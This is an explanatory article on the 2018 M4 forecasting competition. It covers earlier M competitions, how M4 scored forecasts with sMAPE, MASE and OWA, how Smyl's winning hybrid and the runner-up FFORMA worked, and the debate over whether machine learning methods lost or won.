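# The M4 forecasting competition, the N-BEATS result and the dispute over forecasting benchmarks

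## Forecasting competitions and the question M4 was meant to settle

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular times, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's quarterly output. Time series forecasting predicts future values from past ones. In a forecasting competition, organisers hold back the most recent values of a shared set of series and compare many methods' forecasts with them. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run with changing teams since 1982. The fourth, M4, was held in 2018 and used 100,000 series. Its organisers concluded that pure machine learning methods, which learn from data without a built-in statistical forecasting model, were not competitive. A year later a pure neural network, N-BEATS, scored better on the M4 data than the competition's winner had.

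### What a forecasting test consists of

Suppose a shop has 84 monthly totals of umbrella sales. To test a method, a researcher gives it the first 66 months, called the training data, and hides the last 18, called the test data. Month 66 is the forecast origin, the last month of data the method can use, and the horizon is 18 months. For each hidden month, the method returns a point forecast, a single number with no statement of uncertainty. Some methods also return a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability such as 95%.

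Hiding the test data matters because a method can match the past closely and still forecast badly. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a model's forecast accuracy can only be measured on data that was not used to fit it.

A 10% error is poor for a series that hardly moves and excellent for one that fluctuates widely, so forecasters compare every method with a naive one that takes no skill. The plain naive forecast repeats the last value. Umbrella sales in November are a poor guide to sales in June, so the seasonal naive forecast instead repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. M4's reference method, Naïve2, adjusts the series for seasonality, repeats the last adjusted value and then restores the seasonal pattern.

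These baselines are harder to beat than they look. If a series is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best possible. Share prices are close to random walks. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study across several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no better than the naive one.

### The main families of method

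Exponential smoothing goes back to Robert Brown's work after the Second World War on demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, which had to run on mechanical calculators. In its simplest form it keeps a running estimate of the series' level and updates it with each new observation:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the latest month counts for 30% of the estimate, the month before for 21%, the one before that for 14.7%, and so on. The forecast is the final level, carried forward as a flat line. Holt's version adds a trend, and the damped version gradually flattens that trend as the horizon grows.

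ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) come from the work of the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. An ARIMA model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series drifts, the model first replaces it with the changes from one period to the next. Experts once studied charts to decide how many past values and errors to include, but software now does this with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

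A combination runs several methods and takes the mean or median of their forecasts. The usual explanation for why this helps is that the methods pick up different features of the series and make different mistakes, some of which cancel.

Machine learning methods assume much less about the shape of the series. A small neural network might take the last five values as input and predict the next one. Training adjusts its weights until its predictions on past data come close to the actual values.

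The line between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods is blurry. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) called the distinction tribal. They observed that, in practice, "statistical" tends to mean variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" means either everything else or just neural networks and random forests. They proposed other distinctions, and one of these, whether a method is local or global, matters a great deal for M4.

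A local method fits a separate model to each series. A global method trains one model on all the series together, so what it learns from 10,000 other products can inform the forecast for umbrellas. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that a global algorithm can produce any forecasts that a local one can, even though it must use the same function for every series. This is possible because the function takes the observed series as its input, so it can treat different series differently. The proof does not show that training will find such a function, because that depends on the data.

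How well a neural network forecasts depends largely on whether it is trained on one series, as a local model, or on many, as a global model. Januschowski and colleagues pointed out that a single series usually holds too little data to fit more than a few parameters reliably, while a global network can have millions if there are enough related series to train it on. Earlier studies had mostly used networks as local models, with mixed results. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that global models are now common and that most forecasting studies include at least one in their comparisons.

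### The competitions before M4

The M competitions began as a response to insulting criticism of a 1979 study. That year, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon presented a comparison of forecasting methods on 111 series to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Simple exponential smoothing had done better than ARIMA, and averages of methods had done better than the methods that went into them. Neither result should be possible if each series follows a true model and the analyst has found it. Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that the statistician Maurice Priestley held to the idea of a true model, and Chris Chatfield suggested that the presenters were more comfortable with easy procedures than with ARIMA.

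So for the next round Makridakis let specialists run their own methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported on 24 methods and 1,001 series, with horizons of 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years. The earlier findings largely held. Complex methods did not necessarily forecast better than simple ones, and combinations were on average more accurate than the methods they combined. Accuracy also depended on the horizon, and the ranking of methods changed with the error measure. The organisers let ARIMA run on only a sample of 111 series because its expert needed more than an hour for each. The paper also warned readers against looking for "winners" or "losers", though later competitions offered prize money.

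The second competition addressed a remaining objection, that real forecasters know things a series does not contain, such as a coming strike or a broken machine. In *The M2-competition* (1993), five forecasters received 29 series, 23 of them from four companies, and could ask the companies for any information they wanted. They forecast 15 months ahead, saw the outcome a year later and forecast again. The results differed little or not at all from those of the earlier studies. With 29 series, though, only a fairly large benefit from inside knowledge would have been detectable.

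The third competition, whose results appeared in 2000, was large again, with 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography. Makridakis and Hibon called it "a final attempt" to settle the matter. The winner was a new method, Theta, and the organisers again concluded that simple methods do well. Hyndman is sceptical. Theta's inventors had described it in such a complicated way that nobody could have called it simple in 2000. Three years later, Hyndman and a colleague showed that it is equivalent to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. The other top performer, the commercial program ForecastPro, was not simple.

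Only one neural network took part in M3. Its average error on sMAPE, a percentage measure, was 14.1%, compared with 13.0% for Theta and 15.5% for Naïve2. A follow-up competition in 2006 was open to neural networks and used 111 of the monthly M3 series. It drew more than 60 algorithms, none of which outperformed the original M3 contestants. Hyndman thought the series were too short to fit a good network, since the longest had only 126 observations.

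How sturdy is the recurring finding about simple methods and combinations? Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, ran a common set of methods on the data of three competitions. Some of their sMAPE results, in per cent:

| Method | 1982 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve2 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
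| Theta | 16.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice of version | 15.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 16.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Average of the two automatic methods | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 |

Combining forecasts still works well. The plain average beats both of the methods it combines on all three data sets, by 0.2 to 0.4 points over the better one. The evidence for any particular simple method is weaker, since Theta, which won M3, does slightly worse than Naïve2 on the 1982 series. ARIMA, which did poorly in the early competitions, has caught up with exponential smoothing on the M4 data, mainly because software became better at choosing the model.

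### The 2018 comparison

By 2018 the argument had moved from ARIMA to machine learning. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (PLOS ONE, 2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos say a 2017 article prompted their study by claiming remarkably accurate neural network forecasts of share prices. They asked its authors for the details needed to replicate it but never got an answer. They then tested eight statistical methods, including Naïve2, and ten machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series, holding out the last 18 months of each.

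For forecasts one month ahead, the seven statistical methods other than Naïve2 had sMAPE errors between 7.1% and 7.3% after a standard transformation of the data. The best machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, had an error of 8.2%. Eight of the ten machine learning methods did worse than Naïve2, which had an error of 8.6%. The worst, at 11.7%, was an LSTM, a more elaborate network designed to retain information over long sequences. A standard neural network fit the training data better than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately.

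The two best networks then forecast the full 18-month horizon. The Bayesian network's error averaged 12.1% over that horizon, compared with 10.9% for Theta and 12.8% for Naïve2.

The paper's tables are less one-sided than its abstract, which states that statistical methods dominated on both error measures and at every horizon. The second measure, MASE, scales errors by those of a simple repeat-the-past forecast. The Bayesian network's MASE averaged 0.93 over the 18 months, which was worse than Theta (0.90) and ARIMA (0.89) but slightly better than Holt's method (0.94) and simple exponential smoothing (0.97), both of which the paper classes as statistical.

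A bigger limitation is that the study trained its networks locally, on one series of at most 126 months at a time. Januschowski and colleagues would expect a large network to fail in that setting. They objected in particular to the paper's sweeping statement that machine learning models are less accurate than statistical ones. Makridakis and colleagues were fairly careful in their closing pages, acknowledging that the result might be specific to the M3 data, that longer series might let networks train properly, and that only further tests on other data could settle the question. They announced that the first such test was already under way.

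### M4 and N-BEATS in order

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) wrote in *The M4 Competition* that M4 was meant to repeat the earlier competitions with many more series, include machine learning methods, and score prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. New data were also desirable for a practical reason, because researchers had been testing methods on the M3 series for almost 20 years with the test values known. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) conceded in *The M4 competition* that methods had come to overfit those series, with some settings chosen because they gave good results on the known test values.

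The competition opened on 1 January 2018 and closed on 31 May, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. It drew 49 submissions. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. On 4 July the organisers released the test data, which anyone could then use to score a forecast.

N-BEATS appeared in May 2019, almost a year after the M4 deadline, with a reported error about 3% lower than Smyl's on the same 100,000 series. It was never an entry, although people often say that it won M4. Smyl had to submit his forecasts before the actual values were available, whereas the test set had been public for ten months when N-BEATS appeared.

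## How M4 turned forecasts into one score

M4 ranked point forecasts by a single number, the overall weighted average (OWA), and ranked prediction intervals separately. A lower OWA is better. Naïve2 scores exactly 1, and Smyl's winning entry scored 0.821. Each entry's OWA summarises more than a million forecasts, and the organisers could reasonably have made different choices at several steps of the calculation.

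### The series and the rules

The organisers drew M4's 100,000 series from a database of 900,000. They grouped the series by frequency, which is the interval between values, and set a horizon for each group. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, list the sizes of the groups and the lengths of the training series:

| Frequency | Number of series | Steps to forecast | Shortest and longest training series |
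|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 and 835 values |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 and 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 and 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 and 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 and 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 and 960 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the collection. The organisers sorted the series into six subject areas. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021), which tests an extension of N-BEATS on M4, gives the counts: 25,121 microeconomic series, 24,534 financial, 19,402 macroeconomic, 18,798 industrial, 8,708 demographic and 3,437 classed as "other". All the hourly series are in the "other" group.

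The organisers split each series once, holding back the last 6 values of every yearly series, the last 18 of every monthly series and so on, and gave entrants the rest. Each method therefore forecast each series only once, from a single origin.

Entrants saw each series' values, frequency and subject area, but not what it measured. The organisers also withheld the starting dates, according to their code repository, *M4 methods*. Castle and colleagues, who entered the competition, wrote that nobody could therefore use expert knowledge of a particular market, and that linking related series was a problem because one might end years before another. They also found "daily" ambiguous, since it could mean a five-day or a seven-day week. To test their own method, they hid a further stretch of each training series, as long as the forecast horizon, and forecast it.

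A complete entry contained 1,277,717 point forecasts, about two thirds of them for monthly series. Of 248 participants, 50 forecast all the series, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The repository has 49 valid entries, ten benchmark methods and two "standards of comparison", which together make up the 61 methods in the title of the main report by Makridakis and colleagues. Two of the organisers, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, entered a modified version of Theta but were not eligible for the University of Nicosia's €27,000 in prize money.

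### sMAPE and MASE

M4 measured the error on each series in two ways. The first, which M3 had also used, is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = (200 / H) × Σ |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

Here y is the actual value, ŷ is the forecast, and the sum runs over the H hidden steps. Half of |y| + |ŷ| is the average size of the actual value and the forecast, so each term gives the error as a percentage of that average. An ordinary percentage error divides by the actual value alone and becomes very large when that value is close to zero, whereas sMAPE can never exceed 200%. Because sMAPE also divides by the forecast, it slightly favours forecasts that are too high.

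The second measure is the mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They left out the rankings that earlier M competitions had used alongside error measures, because a method's rank depends on how many others take part and does not show how large its errors are. For a training series of T values,

MASE = (average of |y − ŷ| over the H hidden steps) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data, from t = m + 1 to T)

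The denominator is the average change between values m steps apart. M4 set m to 12 for monthly series, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for yearly, weekly and daily. So for a monthly series, the denominator is the average error that the seasonal naive forecast would have made in the training data.

Castle and colleagues learned the values of m only after the competition had ended. Their own method had assumed a yearly cycle of 52 weeks for weekly series, but the scoring used m = 1. The choice of m affected how much a weekly series counted in the overall average, but not which forecast was best for a given series, because the denominator is the same for every method.

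At longer horizons, a forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast. The denominator covers changes over a single lag, while a yearly series has up to six years to drift away from its last known value. Naïve2 itself has an average MASE of 3.974 on the yearly series and 1.063 on the monthly ones. Growth can also raise the MASE. Castle and colleagues worked out that when a series grows by a roughly steady percentage, the MASE of a one-step-ahead naive forecast rises with the length of the series, because the most recent changes are much larger than the early ones that pull down the denominator.

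sMAPE also depends on the level of a series. Adding 1,000 to every value and every forecast shrinks sMAPE but leaves MASE unchanged. In the 1982 competition, the ranking of methods had changed with the error measure, which was a reason to use more than one.

### A small example

Suppose a shop's yearly umbrella sales were 90, 100, 95, 105, 110 and 100. A method forecasts the next four years:

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Error | Error as % of the average of forecast and actual |
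|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 104 | 96 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 106 | 114 | 8 | 7.27 |
| 9 | 108 | 112 | 4 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 20 | 16.67 |

The sMAPE is the mean of the last column, 8.89%. For the MASE, the average error is (8 + 8 + 4 + 20) / 4 = 10. In the training data, sales changed by 10, 5, 10, 5 and 10 from one year to the next, an average of 8. The MASE is therefore 10 / 8 = 1.25.

The naive forecast would have been 100 for every year, giving an average error of 15, a MASE of 1.88 and an sMAPE of 13.64%. The method beats it on both MASE and sMAPE, even though the method's own MASE is above 1.

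### Two printed versions of MASE

*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) gives a different denominator, which averages the changes over the training and test values together, from t = m + 1 to T + H. *Forecasting with sktime* (Löning and Király, 2020) gives the same version in its replication of M4. In the umbrella example, the hidden years add changes of 4, 18, 2 and 18. The average of all nine changes is 9.11, and the MASE falls from 1.25 to 1.10. With this version, a series that becomes more erratic in the test period gets a larger denominator, which makes the errors there look smaller.

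M4 computed the denominator of the MASE from the training values only. *The R codes*, a script that accompanies a 2024 article by Sbrana and Silvestrini, does the same in a scoring function adapted from code on GitHub. On the yearly series, the script gives the benchmark Comb a MASE of 3.282, and the published figure is 3.280. The two figures would probably differ more if M4 had included the test values, because the six test values make up almost a third of the shortest yearly series. Castle and colleagues and *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* also give the formula with training values only.

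The difference in Löning and Király's paper is probably only a slip in the printed formula. Their program reproduced Naïve2's official average MASE of 1.912 to the third decimal, whereas the printed formula should give a different value. The formula alone doesn't show what the N-BEATS program computed, but the N-BEATS sMAPE results don't depend on this denominator.

### Naïve2 and Comb

Naïve2 supplies the scale for OWA, so its details affect every score. *R/benchmarks.R*, an adaptation of the organisers' benchmark code, shows the steps for a monthly series:

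1. Check whether the series is seasonal. The code measures the correlation between values 12 months apart and compares it with a threshold at the 10% significance level. A series with less than three years of data counts as non-seasonal.
2. If the series is seasonal, divide each value by a moving average centred on it and covering a year. The average ratio for each calendar month is that month's seasonal factor. Then divide the series by these factors.
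3. Repeat the last adjusted value for the whole horizon.
4. Multiply each forecast by the factor for its month.

Say umbrella sales have a seasonal factor of 1.4 in November and 0.7 in June. If the series ends in November with sales of 140, the adjusted value is 100 and the June forecast is 70. For yearly and daily series, the code skips the seasonal steps and Naïve2 repeats the last value.

Castle and colleagues criticised the seasonality test for finding seasonality too often. Its threshold assumes that neighbouring values are not strongly related, but in most M4 series each value is very close to the one before. When they applied the test to the changes in the logarithm of each series, it found fewer seasonal series. Löning and Király noticed that the organisers' R program, which produced the statistical benchmarks, tested for seasonality differently from their Python program, which produced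 the machine learning ones.

Comb, short for combination, was the benchmark the organisers expected a good method to beat. It is the unweighted average of the forecasts from simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and damped Holt. All three use the same seasonal adjustment as Naïve2.

Comb's overall OWA of 0.898 is clearly better than Naïve2's, but it does badly on the hourly series, where its OWA is 1.556 and its MASE is nearly twice Naïve2's. A likely reason is that Holt's method extends its trend in a straight line for 48 steps.

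The other benchmarks included two simple neural networks, whose original results are no longer a good reference. Löning and Király rebuilt them and got sMAPE values 5% to 62% lower for one and 9% to 33% lower for the other, depending on the frequency, which they attributed to improvements in the underlying software libraries. Both networks still did worse than Naïve2 on OWA. The results for the naive benchmarks were the same as in the competition. Naïve2 is a good choice for a scale because anyone can reproduce it exactly.

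### From two averages to 0.821

To get from single series to an overall score, the organisers first averaged the errors within each series and then averaged the results over all 100,000 series. An hourly series with 48 forecasts counts as one series, and so does a yearly series with six. This gives each method one average sMAPE and one average MASE. The OWA compares both with Naïve2's:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naïve2 + MASE / MASE of Naïve2)

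Oreshkin and colleagues list the winner's sMAPE and OWA but not the MASE. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* has all the figures needed:

| Method | Average sMAPE | Average MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 11.374 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| Comb | 12.555 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Naïve2 | 13.564 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

These totals agree with the separate results for the six frequencies, weighted by the number of series in each. For Smyl's entry, the calculation is:

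- sMAPE: 11.374 / 13.564 = 0.839
- MASE: 1.536 / 1.912 = 0.803
- OWA: (0.839 + 0.803) / 2 = 0.821

Smyl's OWA is 17.9% lower than Naïve2's but only 8.6% lower than Comb's, so a percentage improvement on M4 means little unless the report names the method used for comparison.

The OWA divides every entry's average sMAPE by Naïve2's 13.564 and its average MASE by Naïve2's 1.912. Cutting the average sMAPE by one percentage point therefore lowers the OWA by 0.037, as does cutting the average MASE by 0.14. A more accurate version of Naïve2 would raise every entry's OWA, but it could change their order only if it changed the ratio between the two divisors.

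The organisers published the Naïve2 forecasts along with the entries, so researchers can still score new methods on the same scale. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) does this for TimesFM-3, a time series foundation model from Google. Such models learn from many series in advance and then forecast new ones without further training.

### A ratio of averages

OWA averages a method's errors over all series, then divides by Naïve2's average. Dividing series by series and then averaging the ratios can change whether the method scores better than Naïve2.

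On the umbrella series, the method had an sMAPE of 8.89% and the naive forecast 13.64%. For yearly data, the naive forecast is the same as Naïve2. On a second series that hardly moves, Naïve2 might have an sMAPE of 1% and the method 2%.

| | Method | Naïve2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella series | 8.89 | 13.64 | 0.65 |
| Steady series | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | 5.45 | 7.32 | 0.74 (ratio of averages) or 1.33 (average of ratios) |

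M4's procedure gives 0.74, so the method looks 26% better than Naïve2. Dividing each series' error by Naïve2's error before averaging gives 1.33, so the method looks 33% worse. The umbrella series has larger errors, so it dominates the first result. The steady series dominates the second because Naïve2 is almost perfect on it.

*Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) uses the official OWA alongside a series-level version, sOWA, which Lichtendahl and Winkler introduced in 2020. For each series, sOWA divides the method's sMAPE and MASE by Naïve2's and averages the two ratios. This stops series with large errors from dominating the score. However, if Naïve2 is almost exactly right on a series, even a small error produces a very large ratio, and if Naïve2 is exactly right, the ratio is undefined.

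A milder version of the same problem has already produced two scores for the M4 winner. Löning and Király print the official OWA formula, but their results table gives Smyl's entry a total of 0.833. The same forecasts scored 0.821 in the competition. Calculating OWA separately for each of the six frequencies and then averaging the results, weighted by the number of series, gives 0.833.

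## What M4 found and what its organisers concluded

Smyl's hybrid won M4 with an OWA of 0.821. The next six places went to combinations of existing methods. The best pure machine learning entry came 23rd with 0.915, slightly behind the organisers' benchmark Comb.

### The final ranking

Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, list how far each of the ten best entries improved on Comb. Since Comb's OWA was 0.898, their percentages give the scores of the first eight entries:

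| Rank | Entry | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential smoothing joined to a neural network | 0.821 |
| 2 | Combination with weights set by machine learning | 0.838 |
| 3 | Weighted combination of statistical methods | 0.841 |
| 4 | Combination of statistical methods, different for each frequency | 0.842 |
| 5 | Weighted combination of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.843 |
| 6 | Median of four statistical methods | 0.848 |
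| 7 | Average of statistical methods | 0.860 |
| 8 | Theta on transformed data | 0.861 |
| 23 | Best pure machine learning entry | 0.915 |

The eighth-placed entry was the highest-ranked one to use a single statistical method. The entries in third to seventh place also used no machine learning, but each combined several methods.

The second-placed and sixth-placed entries differ by 0.010 in OWA. The sixth-placed entry takes the median of four standard forecasts, and the more elaborate weighting used in second place reduced the OWA by only about 1% in comparison.

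The other five pure machine learning entries came 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th, all behind Naïve2. The ranking has more than 49 places because it includes the benchmarks, for a total of 61 methods. Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, put the number of methods at 60. That figure could be the 50 complete submissions in the organisers' first announcement plus the ten benchmarks, or it could be a round number.

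### How Smyl's hybrid works

Smyl wanted to fix a weakness of global neural networks, which are trained across many series. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) explain in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that these networks tend to average their responses too much, so their forecasts are not specific enough to each series. Seasonality was a particular problem in M4 because the series had no dates and came from many sources. Exponential smoothing handles the seasonality of a single series well, but it learns nothing from other series and usually assumes a straight-line trend.

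Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how the entry joins the two. For a monthly series, the steps are:

1. Use exponential smoothing to track the series' level and its seasonal factors. Each new observation updates both:

   new level = α × (value / seasonal factor) + (1 − α) × old level

   new seasonal factor = β × (value / level) + (1 − β) × old seasonal factor

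Each series has its own α, β and starting seasonal factors, but no trend term. The method takes a window of recent values and divides each by the latest level and by its month's seasonal factor. It then takes logarithms, which limits the influence of outliers. A neural network shared by many series receives the result, along with the series' subject area, and returns 18 numbers, one for each month of the horizon. To reverse the rescaling, the method calculates each forecast as exp(network output) × latest level × seasonal factor.

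The network predicts how the series will move away from its current level. If the umbrella series ends at a level of 100 and June has a seasonal factor of 0.7, a network output of 0.05 for June gives a forecast of 1.051 × 100 × 0.7 = 73.6. An output of zero gives 70, the same as Naïve2's forecast in the earlier example.

Dividing by the level also preserves information about growth. Rescaling every series to run from 0 to 1 would make growth from 100 to 110 look much like growth from 100 to 200.

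Smyl trained the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the forecast error. The seasonal adjustment was therefore fitted to reduce forecast error, whereas a standard adjustment is made beforehand using a separate statistical criterion.

The network is an LSTM. This type came last in the organisers' 2018 comparison, where each network learned from one series at a time. Smyl used a "dilated" version, which can also draw on its internal state from several steps earlier. For monthly series, some layers used the state from 3, 6 or 12 months earlier.

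Smyl made two adjustments after testing the method on data held back from the training series. The first forecasts tended to be too high, so Smyl changed the training penalty. For monthly series, the penalty for an error of 10 was 5.1 if the forecast was too high and 4.9 if it was too low. Smyl also penalised abrupt changes in the growth of the estimated level. With a smooth level, the network mainly fitted the trend and stopped fitting spurious seasonal patterns. Smyl thought it conceivable that the entry would not have won without this second penalty.

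The final forecast averaged six to nine training runs, and each run averaged the forecasts from its last four or five passes through the data. For monthly and quarterly data, each run also split the set of series in half and trained a separate network on each half. For the other frequencies, several networks trained side by side and gradually specialised in the series they forecast best.

The winning entry mainly combined exponential smoothing for each series, a network shared across series, and heavy averaging. Smyl's paper gives no M4 score for any of these on its own, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The method did less well on daily and weekly series. Smyl had concentrated on the three frequencies that made up 95% of the data, and later improved the daily and weekly forecasts by letting the smoothing parameters change faster during training.

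### The weighted combination in second place

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) combined forecasts from existing methods, using machine learning to set the weight of each. The organisers described the pool as seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, but *Methodology* (Montero-Manso, 2018) lists one small neural network and eight statistical methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta and two naive forecasts.

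To learn the weights, the team needed to know which methods suit which series. They hid the last part of each training series, ran all nine methods on the rest and calculated the forecast errors with M4's measure. They also described each series by 42 features, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and how closely each value was related to the one before.

The team then trained gradient-boosted trees to predict good weights from the features. This technique builds a sequence of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For every series, the trees produce one score per method, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

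weight of method i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all methods

Say there are only three methods, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If they forecast umbrella sales of 80, 70 and 100, the combined forecast is 79.4.

During training, the trees minimised the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, not the error of the combined forecast. If actual sales are 78, the three methods miss by 2, 8 and 22, a weighted average of 5.3. The combined forecast misses by 1.4 because the errors partly cancel. The training therefore did not account for which methods cancel each other's errors well. Montero-Manso used these weights because they are less prone to overfitting than unrestricted weights.

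The pool and the features could also be improved. Ankile and Krange (2022) did significantly better on the M4 data with a more diverse pool and mostly automatically generated features, as they report in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*.

The organisers reran most of the methods on standard hardware. In those runs, according to the software company SAS, the winner took 6 days and the runner-up 32 days to forecast all 100,000 series, compared with 12 seconds for the plain naive forecast.

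### The organisers' findings

The University of Nicosia announced five findings soon after the competition. One was that the top two entries had produced unusually realistic prediction intervals. The other four concerned point forecasts:

- Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.
- The most accurate method was a hybrid, with an sMAPE almost 10% lower than Comb's.
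- The second most accurate was a combination whose weights came from a machine learning algorithm.
- None of the six pure machine learning methods beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve2.

Makridakis concluded that single methods of either kind "are of limited value" and that hybrids and combinations were the way forward.

The organisers had expected pure machine learning to do badly. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* that they registered ten predictions two and a half months before the competition ended. According to the forecasting researcher Robert Fildes, one was that machine learning methods would generally not be more accurate than statistical ones. Registering the prediction rules out the suspicion that the organisers made up their explanation afterwards, but the result for pure machine learning still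 rests on only six entries.

The finding on combinations has the most support. The entries ranked second to seventh were all combinations, and the winner averaged many networks. In the special issue's editorial, Makridakis and colleagues add that the median of the top six entries' forecasts was about as accurate as those entries on M4's measures.

Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, objected to a stronger claim, that forecasters should not try to choose a single method for each series. M4's results compare combinations with one method applied to every series, or to every series of a given frequency, but not with a rule that picks a method for each series. Fildes and a colleague had earlier found, using M3's monthly data, that a series' characteristics help to show whether choosing or combining will work better, although the differences were small. The runner-up's approach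 allows for both, since it can give almost all the weight to one method.

The organisers also concluded that complex methods could now clearly beat simple ones. In their closing paper, Makridakis and colleagues describe M4 as the beginning of a "forecasting spring". They put Theta's improvement over Naïve2 in M3 at 2.46% and Smyl's in M4 at 19.3%, but these percentages aren't comparable. The M3 figure is the difference in percentage points between Naïve2's sMAPE of about 15.5% and Theta's of about 13.0%. The M4 figure is how much larger Naïve2's sMAPE was than Smyl's (13.564 / 11.374 = 1.193). As a reduction in Naïve2's error, both improvements are about 16%.

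Smyl's result is still strong evidence for complex methods, because Theta's sMAPE on the M4 data was only about 9% below Naïve2's. But it doesn't show that the best method's lead over Naïve2 had grown since M3.

### What six machine learning entries can show

By SAS's count, only eight of the 49 entries used machine learning. Six were pure machine learning methods, and the other two came first and second. Yet the University of Nicosia writes on its competition page that M4 "incorporated all major forecasting methods", including those based on artificial intelligence.

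Six self-selected entries are weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole class of methods. A single better program could overturn the general claim, and N-BEATS did so a year later. The six also performed very differently from one another, with the best scoring an OWA only 2% higher than Comb's and the other five doing worse than Naïve2. Fildes stressed that how well machine learning methods perform depends heavily on how their users prepare the data. Smyl's many adjustments illustrate this.

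Series length is another complication. If a network uses six years of data to forecast the next six, the shortest yearly training series, with 13 values, provides only two training examples. That is far too few for a local network, which is trained on a single series, but a global network can train on all 23,000 yearly series, which together provide at least 46,000 examples. Short series therefore explain poor results from local networks much better than poor results from global ones. They still limited Smyl, who had to keep the input windows small and could usually hold back only one stretch of each series to test design choices.

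M4 also gave entrants no explanatory variables, such as prices, promotions or the weather. Smyl noted that machine learning had succeeded in energy forecasting, where series are often long and come with such variables. Fildes cited a retail study in which a carefully applied machine learning method was over 10% more accurate than standard methods that used only a series' own past. M4 could not test this advantage, so its results apply only to forecasts made from past values.

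The biggest difficulty is how to classify Smyl's winning method. The organisers called it a hybrid. Fildes pointed out that it had produced the best forecasts and called it a machine learning method, which would mean that machine learning won M4.

Fildes has a good case, especially for yearly series. These have no seasonality, so exponential smoothing contributes only a running level, controlled by one smoothing parameter per series. The method uses this level to rescale the data, and the network does the rest of the forecasting. The statistical part matters more for monthly series. Before M4, Smyl had tried neural networks on the M3 data after removing seasonality in a separate step. The networks beat the classical methods on the yearly series but not on the monthly ones.

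Smyl and colleagues nevertheless accepted the organisers' interpretation, writing that pure machine learning and neural network methods had done worse than standard algorithms. This was broadly true of the methods entered in M4. Fildes also dismissed as "fanciful" the idea, promoted by some software suppliers, that off-the-shelf machine learning would automatically improve accuracy. M4 is much better evidence for that narrower warning than for a general conclusion about pure machine learning.

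### The organisers' replies

The 2020 special issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting* carried six discussion papers and ten commentaries on M4, and the organisers replied to several of them in the closing paper. They accepted the argument by Januschowski and colleagues that there is no deep division between statistical and machine learning methods. They wrote that there was no reason for "this artificial distinction" to continue, and called Smyl's entry the best example of what the two fields could gain from each other. This is in tension with their finding about pure machine learning, which depends on the distinction, and they do not return to the six pure machine learning entries in the closing paper.

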